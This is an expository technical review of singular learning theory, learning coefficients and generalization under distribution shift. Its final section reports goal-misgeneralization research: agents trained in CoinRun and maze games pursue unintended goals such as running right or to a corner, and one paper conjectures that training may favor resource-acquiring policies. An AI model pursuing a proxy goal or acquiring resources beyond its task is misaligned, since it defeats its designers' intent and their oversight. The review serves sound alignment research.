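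The inequality for neural networks still holds under concept shift, but it is much less useful because it compares the learner with a single reference network over the whole sequence, and that network has to fit both the old rule and the new one. Take a regression with one slope and inputs of 1 or −1, and let the true slope change from 0 to 2 halfway through. The best single slope is 1, and its excess loss is half a nat on every example. Because the total loss doesn't depend on the order of the examples, the Bayesian learner's average excess loss also approaches half a nat. If some feature of the input indicates which rule applies, a network that uses this feature can fit both halves, and the bound is informative again.

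### From networks to programs and back

The two bounds have the same form, but a network's prior might favor very different rules than a prior over programs does. Bushnaq states two conjectures about this, both for computers with limited time and memory.

Conjecture 1 is that a mixture of programs predicts nearly as well as any network w*. The mixture's total loss would exceed the network's by at most log(1/P(Wε)), plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus a small loss per example from rounding. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough resources can simulate any network to the required precision.

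Conjecture 2 is the reverse, that Bayesian learning on a network predicts nearly as well as any program. The network's total error would exceed the program's by at most the program's length, plus a term for building a universal computer inside the network, plus ε per example. If the conjecture held, a network would learn any rule with a short program while making correspondingly little total error, even on inputs unlike those in training.

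Bushnaq expects Conjecture 2 to fail for network architectures in general. The proof's definition of a network covers any family of functions with real parameters, including polynomials, and a uniform prior over polynomials probably doesn't resemble one over programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps and feed them back in as input.

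Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers. The comments on *From SLT to AIT* explain that this is difficult because a short program must leave the unused weights completely free, like the ignored bits of a longer program. A strongly negative bias keeps a neuron from firing for most values of its other weights, but very large values would still make it fire, so those weights are only partly free. In Bushnaq's constructions, the program length ends up multiplied by a factor greater than 1. Bushnaq had not attempted a proof for recurrent networks.

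The comments on an earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, contain a more fundamental disagreement. One of Lau's coauthors on the local learning coefficient argued that program length matters in Solomonoff induction only because someone chose a prior that favors short programs. With continuous parameters, the prior's density at the truth affects only a constant term, which λ log n outweighs for large n. Bushnaq replied that recurrent networks favor short programs without a prior chosen for that purpose, because short programs leave more weights free and so occupy more volume. On this view, program length would enter through λ itself. Both agreed that program length could then give only an upper bound on λ, since a network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions than simulating a computer. The argument still requires a network construction that leaves enough freedom in the unused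 weights.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a result close to Conjecture 1. They construct a program that picks a region of parameter space at random according to the prior, generates an example from the parameter at its center, and keeps shrinking the region as it generates more. By example t, the region is so small that the error in log probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to no more than π²/6, about 1.6 nats, however long the sequence is, so there is no cost of ε per example. For every possible data string,

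(Solomonoff code length) ≤ F(n) + constant

where the constant includes the length of the program that describes the model. The inequality itself needs no assumption about where the data come from. Troiani and Murfet use independent, identically distributed data only to replace F(n) with the formula that contains λ log n. They assume that the model gives every outcome a probability above some positive minimum, and that these probabilities change at a limited rate as the parameters vary. Their programs have unlimited time, and their data are strings without separate inputs and labels, so the result doesn't settle Conjecture 1 as stated. It also concerns how well programs can imitate networks, whereas explaining how networks generalize would require Conjecture 2.

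The evidence on that question is partial. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. They write that it remains to be seen whether this preference extends to all short programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that the theory will do much to explain the inductive biases of deep networks.

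*Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on the excess loss for large classes of predictors, without using the comparison with programs or assuming that the inputs are random. It uses the number of representative predictors needed to approximate the whole class on any input sequence, rather than a volume.

All of these bounds for Bayesian learners assume an exact average over the posterior or the mixture, which gradient descent does not compute. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an earlier conversation between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry about Bushnaq's idea, discusses parity, where the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some unknown subset of the input are 1. With 50 input bits there are 2^50 subsets, so a Bayesian mixture that weights them equally has a total loss of at most 35 nats on any sequence of inputs.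 The subset is easy to find with linear algebra but hard to find by training a network with gradient descent. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how far the ideal predictor's guarantees still hold for a trained network that only approximates it.

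## Free energy and learning coefficients as predictors of performance on new data

The error bounds for neural networks depend on the volume of parameters that agree on every possible input, which nobody can compute for a large network. However, researchers can measure how the training loss changes near a trained network, and several groups have studied whether such measurements predict performance on other data.

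### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The estimator of Lau and colleagues samples weights near the trained weights w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Ln(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|² )

Here Ln is the average training loss. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the data count, and the localization strength γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [ (average of Ln over the samples) − Ln(w*) ]

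The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, then averaging the excess loss over weights, with each counted in proportion to exp(−nβ × its excess loss), gives λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that the sampler often behaves better at other values.

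The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. Using batches saves computation but removes the guarantee of unbiased sampling, so Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared it with a slower method that uses the full gradient. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also tested deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. The estimates matched the known exact values of λ for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

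*From Global to Local* (2025) found that versions of the sampler that adapt the step size for each weight are more accurate on deep linear networks and less sensitive to the chosen step size. For other networks there is usually no exact value to compare with, so researchers look for settings where the estimate is stable. For small transformers trained on regression tasks, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) varied the step size and nβ until the estimate no longer depended on the step size. It finally used nβ = 30 and eight chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each chain.

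### What the estimate depends on

A quadratic loss shows how the settings affect the result. If the loss curves upward with strength hj in direction j, the average over the sampling distribution is exactly

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβhj / (nβhj + γ)

A direction contributes almost ½ if nβhj is far above γ and almost 0 if nβhj is far below γ. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions that are steep relative to the chosen scale.

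Take the earlier regression in which two features differ by only 0.02 in each training example. The curvature is 2 for changes that affect the sum of the weights and 0.0002 for changes that affect only their difference. The true λ is 1, but with β = 1/log n the formula gives these estimates:

| Training examples | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
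| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

At 10,000 examples, the estimated learning coefficient of one trained model can be either 0.48 or 0.98. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found the same sensitivity in networks. It changed only the sampler's settings, keeping the trained network fixed, and the estimate varied log-linearly with γ. It advises comparing only estimates made with identical settings. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) likewise treats the size of the sampled neighborhood as the scale at which the coefficient is measured.

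The choice of temperature also affects the estimate of λ. Some methods fit a straight line to the average loss at several values of 1/β and take its slope as λ. But Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) point out in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the relationship can be curved for finite n, especially in deep models. They fit a quadratic curve instead, which makes the result less sensitive to the temperatures chosen.

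The estimate λ̂ approximates a learning coefficient only near a local minimum of the loss it uses. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states this condition for reinforcement learning. Computing Ln from labelled test data to handle a distribution shift can therefore fail, because the trained weights may not be near a local minimum of the test loss. In the two-feature regression with identical training features, the weights (0, 1) fit the training data perfectly but have an excess loss of 2 nats at the test input. Samples drawn near these weights with test data move towards lower loss, so λ̂ comes out negative.

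### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

Large networks are usually pretrained on a big general dataset, then fine-tuned for a particular task on a smaller labelled dataset. Anyone who has saved several pretrained versions, called checkpoints, has to choose which one to fine-tune, often before knowing the task.

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose choosing by free energy. If q0 and q1 now stand for the pretraining and fine-tuning data, and the new task has m examples, the downstream free energy of a checkpoint w* is

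−log ∫ exp(−m·K1(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral covers only weights near w*. The final layer stays fixed in this definition and the other weights can move a limited distance. The result is low if many nearby weights do well on the new task. For large m it is approximately

m · (lowest K1 near w*) + λ1 · log m

where λ1 is the local learning coefficient for the new task's loss.

Computing this requires data from the new task. Munn and Wei therefore bound it by quantities from pretraining:

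(lowest K1 near w*) + λ1·(log m)/m ≤ M·K0(w*) + D + λ0·(log m)/m

D is the average divergence between the new and old labelling rules on the new inputs. M is the largest ratio between the new and old joint densities of inputs and labels. The result assumes that M is finite and that λ1 ≤ λ0. Under covariate shift, D is zero, and the inequality combines the earlier bound K1 ≤ M·K0 with the assumption that λ1 ≤ λ0. A finite M guarantees λ1 ≤ λ0 if the model contains the truth, but not otherwise. For example, in the earlier regression y = a²x + noise, changing the proportions of the two inputs doubled λ.

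When the labelling rule changes, the inequality can fail. Suppose there is only one input, its two labels were equally common in pretraining, and the new task always has the first label. Suppose also that the best nearby network gives that label a probability of 0.25. Then M is 2, K0 is 0.14 and D is 0.69. If the learning coefficients are equal, the inequality implies that K1 is at most 0.98 nats, but K1 is 1.39. The proof replaces a density ratio by its maximum inside an average whose terms can be negative. This step is valid if the ratio depends only on the input.

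The inequality is a reason to choose the checkpoint with the lowest m·M·K0 + λ0·log m. This is the earlier trade-off between loss and λ, with the loss weighted M times as heavily. In the earlier example, the more complex checkpoint has a loss 0.01 nats lower and a λ higher by 10. Raising M from 1 to 5 reduces the number of new-task examples needed to favor that checkpoint from about 9,100 to about 1,460.

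### What the fine-tuning experiments measured

Munn and Wei tested the criterion on CIFAR-FS, a 100-class photograph dataset split into separate groups of classes. They pretrained an 18-layer network on 64 classes and fine-tuned it on 20 others. To estimate the pretraining free energy, they averaged n·Ln over weights sampled near each checkpoint. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum because earlier work had shown that these settings affect the free energy.

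In one test, the network learned all 20 new classes from 480 images each. In the other, it learned five classes from five images each, and Munn and Wei averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. The table shows the correlation between each pretraining measure and accuracy after fine-tuning, across 85 checkpoints. Geometric complexity measures how strongly the network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse measures how tightly the internal activations for each class cluster.

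| Pretraining measure | All 20 classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Lower free energy was associated with higher accuracy in both tests, and its advantage over the other measures was much larger when labels were scarce. A different network on another image dataset showed the same pattern.

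These are strong correlations, but the 85 checkpoints come from only 17 training settings, each repeated with five random seeds. Free energy also combines the training loss with λ. With 38,400 pretraining images, a difference of 0.001 nats in loss changes the free energy as much as a difference of 3.6 in λ, so the correlations don't show how well λ alone would predict performance. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments. Munn and Wei note that M is infinite when pretraining and fine-tuning share no classes, as in these experiments. They expected a large and diverse set of pretraining classes to make the criterion useful anyway.

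More importantly for distribution shift, the network is trained on new labels before its accuracy is measured, so free energy here predicts how easily a checkpoint adapts, not how it behaves before adaptation. In the regression with two identical training features, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same pretraining free energy if the prior is uniform. Their downstream free energies also have the same leading terms if the neighborhoods are large enough to include weights that are correct at the test input. Yet only (1, 0) predicts correctly at the test input (1, −1) before adaptation, while (0, 1) would need a few labelled examples there to correct it.

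The downstream coefficient also depends on the new data. Ferry and colleagues study low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them, written as a product of two narrow matrices. Treating the network as approximately linear in this correction, they show that λ depends on which weight changes detectably affect the outputs. Which changes do so depends on the activations that the data produce in the frozen network.

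### The dimension of a network's activations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR, 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues look at a network's activations instead of its loss. They trained many image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using several architectures and varying the learning rate, weight penalty and random seed. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

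For each network, they examined the activations just before the final layer. The activations for images of one class form a cloud of points. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions of variation within a cloud that matter for separating it from the other clouds. It describes activations on a set of images, whereas a learning coefficient describes weights.

To measure performance under shift, Chou and colleagues froze the network and trained a new final layer on the different classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with a smaller effective dimension did worse. Across five architectures, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, while accuracy on the original classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor. One sentence on their poster states the opposite relationship, but the poster's correlations agree with the paper. Their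 explanation is that a network with very compressed activations has specialized in the few features its original task needs.

They then applied the idea to publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each of the 20 architectures had two sets of weights. They predicted that the set with higher effective dimension and higher effective utility, a related measure, would do better on nine other datasets, and made no prediction when the differences were too small or inconsistent. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

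This kind of shift involves new classes and new labels, as in Munn and Wei's experiments. When Chou and colleagues instead tested the original classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the pattern disappeared, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The two studies also disagree about neural collapse, so the sign of its correlation with transfer evidently depends on the networks and the test. Tighter clustering of each class went with better transfer in Munn and Wei's experiments, but generally with worse transfer in those of Chou and colleagues.

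### Prediction without new labels

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to covariate shift in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 under many settings. Using only the original images, they computed many measures, including WAIC and several measures of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. They then compared these measures with the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or slightly perturbed images of the same ten classes.

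A measure that ranked the networks well on clean images did not reliably do so on altered ones. Measures based on sharpness, or on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input, were among the best for choosing a network, but none was dependable across architectures and settings. Nakai and colleagues also warn that a small drop in accuracy does not imply high accuracy, because a network that does poorly on its training images has less accuracy to lose.

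No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to correlate local learning coefficients with error under covariate shift. Levine lists predicting behavior outside the training distribution as an open problem. The theory gives no general reason to expect a particular sign for the correlation. In the two-feature regression, the local coefficient is ½ at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it cannot distinguish the right weights from the wrong ones. In the a² model, training on the inputs that gave the lower λ led to the higher test error.

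### Whether the infinite-data coefficient describes real networks

Even without a shift, it is unclear whether λ describes networks at realistic sample sizes. According to a 2026 critique, λ̂ is a useful measure of how much freedom the data leave, but it does not generally reflect the exponent at a singularity. On this view, exact singularities are unstable because almost any change to the model or data gives a flat direction a slight slope. Even where a true singularity exists, revealing its exponent may take far more data than is available.

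The main example is a network with 128 hidden units that learns the zero function:

f(x) = a1·tanh(b1·x) + … + a128·tanh(b128·x)

The inputs follow a standard normal distribution. If we write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which have increasing degree and are uncorrelated under this distribution, the loss is half the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, only odd degrees occur, and the squared coefficient of degree k shrinks roughly like e^(−π√k). Degree k therefore hardly affects the fit until n reaches about e^(π√k), which is about 4 × 10¹³ for k = 99.

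Since each relevant degree adds at most about ½ to λ̂, this gives a rough ceiling of

λ̂ ≤ (log n)² / (4π²)

The ceiling on λ̂ is about 5 at a million examples and 11 at a billion. Sampling experiments matched the predicted growth proportional to (log n)². The critique originally gave the true λ as 64, half the number of output weights, and λ̂ could not reach that value with fewer than about 7 × 10²¹ examples.

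Watanabe and another reader pointed out that 64 is far too high. It comes from considering only the solutions in which every output weight is zero, which gives an upper bound on λ. A better bound comes from making all the input weights b small as well. If each is below δ, the terms in f beyond the first j odd powers of x are at most of order δ^(2j+1). The output weights then only have to make the first j terms equally small. The share of weights that meet these conditions is of order δ^(128+j²+j), while the loss is of order δ^(4j+2), so

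λ ≤ (128 + j² + j) / (4j + 2)

for every j. The lowest value is 5.65, at j = 11. For a network with h hidden units, the bound is about √h/2.

The critic accepted the correction but said the basic problem remained. With the lower value, the rough ceiling no longer rules out reaching the limit at about three million examples in the 128-unit network, an ordinary dataset size. For 10,000 hidden units, λ is of order 50, and the same calculation gives 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. These are the smallest dataset sizes the ceiling allows, and reaching the limit could take more examples. The objection is therefore much weaker for the original example but still serious for wide networks of this type.

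Another reply was that the conclusion depends on the activation function. If one replaces tanh(b·x) with b·x, the network computes a single slope, λ is ½ at every width, and there are no higher-degree terms that begin to matter only as the sample grows. This also limits what Furman and Lau's test can show, because deep linear networks are among the models least likely to approach the limit slowly.

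Polynomial regression is a simple case of the same finite-data effect. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials to 500 examples, with degrees up to about 1,000. The estimates of λ fell below half the degree, and fell further when the inputs covered a narrower range. Narrowing the range does not change the true λ, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the range creates singularities, since different polynomials might agree on it.

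A more likely cause is that high powers of small inputs are tiny. If x is uniformly distributed between −½ and ½, the mean square of x¹⁰ is about 0.00000005. In the formula for quadratic losses, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the weight on x¹⁰, considered alone, would add about 0.000002 to the estimate, although it adds ½ to λ.

### Why this matters more under a shift

When test data come from the training distribution, λ̂ can predict the error better than λ does. The error after n examples is the increase in average free energy from one more example, which depends on the directions that matter at that sample size. In the regression whose features differ by 0.02, this error is 0.78/n after 10,000 examples. The estimate λ̂ with β = 1 and γ = 1 is 0.83, which is closer to 0.78 than the true λ of 1 is. The direction that the data barely constrain causes little error because it has little effect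 on predictions for the training inputs.

Under a shift, that direction can cause most of the error. At the test input (1, −1), the same model has an error of 0.22 nats, nearly 3,000 times its training error, and all of it comes from the difference between the weights. In the expansion of Yamazaki and colleagues, the shifted error depends on lower-order terms. Estimating λ more accurately or measuring λ̂ on training inputs does not provide those terms.

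The effect can be large. Suppose a trained model's output contains an error proportional to the Hermite polynomial of degree 9, with a root-mean-square size of 0.001 on the training inputs. This error adds 0.0000005 nats to the expected loss on those inputs, too little to detect with a million examples. At x = 6, where training inputs almost never fall, the same error changes the output by 4.4 and adds nearly 10 nats.

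## What the theorems say about which objective a network learns

An agent trained to earn rewards can fail in a new situation by acting incompetently, or by competently pursuing something its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known example has the same structure as the regression with two features that always agree in training.

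### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

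If W0 now stands for the set of weights that earn the most reward in training, it contains both networks that seek the coin and networks that run to the right, because both succeed on every training level. On levels where the coin has moved, only the networks that seek the coin remain optimal. This is the counterpart of covariate shift, because the levels have changed but the reward rule has not.

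The success rate on the new levels is weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps of training. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie along the route through the level. According to the paper, the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

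Another unintended objective also fits: instead of "move right", the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic had therefore generalized to a different target from the part of the system that chose the actions.

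In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, even though the reward had not favored color over shape.

To distinguish such behavior from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent was pursuing some reward or that it was following a policy with no goal. On a small grid, their method gave the goal-directed explanation a probability of 0.9999 when an agent went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when an agent got stuck.

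### How many training levels must separate the goals

Training on a few levels that separate the objectives can greatly reduce the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to do this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with the goal placed randomly within a region in one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

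Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold in three maze games. In two, standard training produced the unintended goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one, while in the third, 1% was enough.

They also prove why rare training levels that separate the goals may not help. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these levels make up a share α of training. An agent that fails completely on them but does as well as possible on the rest loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within α of the best possible average reward may therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

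The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable reward, is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can observe which level it is in, one policy can be optimal on all of them. In that case, bringing the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum ensures that the expected regret is at most ε under every distribution over the same levels.

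In practice, when none of the existing levels separated the goals, an adversary that could only select among them could not prevent the failure, but one that could edit levels to separate the goals did. The method depends on estimating regret well, and in one game a version with poor estimates did worse than standard training. It also needs a correct reward on the separating levels, much as the two-feature regression needs labels at (1, −1).

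### Posterior odds between two objectives

The remaining case is the one where no training level separates the goals. The trade-off between loss and λ gives a prediction here, provided that the two objectives, A and B, occupy separate regions of parameter space. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the posterior odds as

log(odds of A over B) ≈ n·(loss of B − loss of A) + (λ of B − λ of A)·log n

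up to smaller terms. If the training losses are equal, the odds are n raised to the difference in λ.

| Difference in λ | Odds at 1,000 examples | Odds at 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 to 1 | 1,000,000,000 to 1 |

If λ is 40 for one objective and 41.5 for the other, the simpler one is a billion times as probable after a million examples. A difference in λ of less than about 0.07 (1/log n at this sample size) changes the odds by less than a factor of three. Which objective is more probable then depends on terms that the formula leaves out, such as the prior.

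Odds as high as a billion to one are easily overturned, because they amount to only 20.7 nats. An average training loss 0.00002 nats lower for the other objective cancels them, and so does a modest difference in the prior. If the weights have standard normal priors, the sum of squared weights only needs to be 41 higher in the favored region, which is a difference of 0.4% in a network with 10,000 weights of typical size 1.

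Distinguishing examples have an even larger effect. Suppose every network in the favored region gives the correct label a probability of about 0.001 on such examples, and networks with the other objective give it nearly 1. Three examples would then cancel the odds in favor of that region. An ideal Bayesian learner would need far fewer distinguishing levels than the 1 to 10% that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found necessary for standard training.

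### From a favored region to a predicted objective

The formula compares regions, but objectives need not correspond to regions. For example, an agent might go to the place with the highest score, where a coin adds a to the score and the end of the level adds b. In training the coin is always at the end, so behavior depends only on a + b. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent goes to it if a is larger than b. The weights for the two objectives occupy adjacent parts of one continuous family, and λ is the same throughout. The data leave the prior over the ratio of a to b unchanged, just as they did for the difference between the weights in the two-feature regression.

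Even if the regions are separate, the networks within each one must also behave alike on test data. In the earlier a·b² model, the posterior favored a flat edge that allowed every test output from 0 to 1. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behavior as long as walls are solid, so a region containing both would not determine what the agent does when it can pass through a wall.

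Using the formula also requires estimating λ from a network that already has each objective, which is impossible for objectives nobody has thought of. Even with both networks, an error of 5 in the difference between the two estimates changes the predicted odds by a factor of 10³⁰ at a million examples. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet expressed more confidence in how the estimate of λ changes during training than in its absolute value. Comparing objectives requires the absolute values, or at least errors that are the same for both networks.

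Finally, networks learn by gradient descent, which need not end up in regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Murfet said in the same interview that training might be more likely to find one class of solutions than another because its coefficient is lower. But if two solutions are far apart in parameter space, it is hard to connect their posterior probabilities with which one training finds.

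### A choice between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet tested the connection on a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). A small transformer reads a sequence of parentheses and decides whether it is correctly nested. The training set omits every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the training set perfectly. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested sequences, and the Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all.

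Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. Most learned Equal-Count, some learned Nested, and the average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31%.

If we treat 31% as the share of networks that learned Nested, the odds against it are only about 2 to 1. The original study used 200,000 distinct training sequences. At that size, ignoring constant terms, the formula gives such odds only if the two values of λ differ by about 0.07. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1. So either the two rules have nearly equal values of λ, or constant terms happen to offset the difference, or gradient training doesn't follow the posterior odds.

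Wang and Murfet next set out to change λ deliberately. For each training sequence, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the local learning coefficient near a Nested network and near an Equal-Count network. They call this response a susceptibility and compute it from a covariance over sampled weights. They then generated more sequences of the types whose susceptibilities differed most between the two networks. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so the new training sets still don't distinguish between the two rules.

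| Training set | Measured change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | higher for Nested, about the same for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | lower for both, especially for Nested | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. All 100 networks trained with them learned Equal-Count, as the theory had predicted from the rise in λ̂, even though such near misses might be expected to teach correct nesting more firmly. By the formula, a rise of ½ multiplies the odds by about 450.

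Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" sequences to raise λ̂ for Equal-Count. The sequences lowered λ̂ for Nested instead, which still moved the networks in the intended direction. The effect was weaker than it would have been if the posterior odds alone decided the outcome. In that case, a relative change of more than about ½ should have turned nearly every network to Nested.

This is the most direct evidence so far that differences in λ can influence which rule a network learns. It doesn't prove that λ is the cause. Changing the training data also changes every gradient step, so the added near misses might make one rule slower to learn for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the link between the posterior and gradient descent a hypothesis that their results support.

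### When the policy produces its own data

Unlike bracket sequences, the training data in CoinRun depend on the network being trained. The agent's actions determine what it sees next, so its data change as it learns, and the usual assumption of independent examples from one distribution fails.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to part of this setting. Regret takes the place of loss, and the posterior probability of a policy is proportional to

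prior · exp(−n · estimated regret)

where n is the number of recorded episodes. Earlier policies produced those episodes, so the paper gives each one an importance weight, the probability of its actions under the policy being judged divided by their probability under the policy that acted. The unknown properties of the environment cancel in this ratio. The resulting formula has the familiar form, n·(regret) + λ log n.

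The theorem allows episodes to come from different policies but assumes that the episodes are independent. In real training they are not, because each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes. The reweighted estimate of regret is still unbiased, but the proof uses a central limit theorem for independent samples, so covering this case would require a different argument.

The theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy, but not in a game of chance, where a lucky episode can beat the best average. The reweighting corrects only for changes in the policy, so if the coin moves after training, the formula doesn't include the regret on the new levels.

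The experiment used a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in some episodes and at a random location in the others. Over three stages of training, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimates of λ in the three stages were 28, 126 and 329. Stopping training in the second stage would leave an agent that goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

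Going to the cheese earns more reward here, so the two goals don't tie. The formula still favors the corner until n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If the estimates are accurate and the regret difference is 0.02, the formula would begin to favor the cheese at about 118,000 episodes.

That number depends on the units of reward, which are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policies and λ unchanged, but moves the change to about 9,200 episodes. Log loss can't be rescaled in this way, because it is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels.

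The same condition predicts how many separating levels are needed. If the corner policy loses r on each level that separates the goals, its regret is αr higher, and the intended goal wins once

α > (difference in λ) · log n / (r·n)

For a difference in λ of 200 and r = 1, the threshold is 1.2% after 200,000 episodes and 0.15% after two million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that substantially longer training made the standard method only slightly more robust in the one game where they report trying it. The direction agrees with the formula, but the formula predicts that the threshold falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of episodes.

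This may be because the agent controls its own experience. A mouse that always runs to the corner rarely reaches cheese elsewhere, so it rarely receives the reward that would correct it. The idealized posterior, by contrast, makes full use of every recorded episode.

With no random placements, corner seekers and cheese seekers have equal regret, and the odds again depend on λ. The estimates of 126 and 329 don't apply to that case, because they come from training data that included random placements. In experiments, agents trained only with cheese in the corner learn to go to the corner.

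*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* also applies the argument to more worrying goals, such as acquiring resources. An agent trained in many environments might do best with a separate strategy for each. But acquiring resources is useful in most of them, and a single policy of doing so might be simpler to represent than many tailored strategies. The posterior could then concentrate on that policy even if its regret is higher. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured the relevant values of λ.

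### Skalse's objection and Murfet's reply

All of this assumes that a low λ corresponds to a recognizable kind of objective. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse denies that the theory can establish this link. He argues that which functions a model tends to learn depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions. The general theorems hold for almost any prior and mapping, so they can't explain why neural networks in particular tend to learn functions that work on new data.

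Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only training example is the point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit equally well. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, and that Bayesian learning would therefore favor it even though it is the most complicated of the five.

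The example doesn't work because changing the constant term always changes the prediction at x = 1 by the same amount, so the local coefficient is ½ at every exact fit. If each function in turn instead generates training labels at many different inputs, λ is 5/2 for all five functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the constant.

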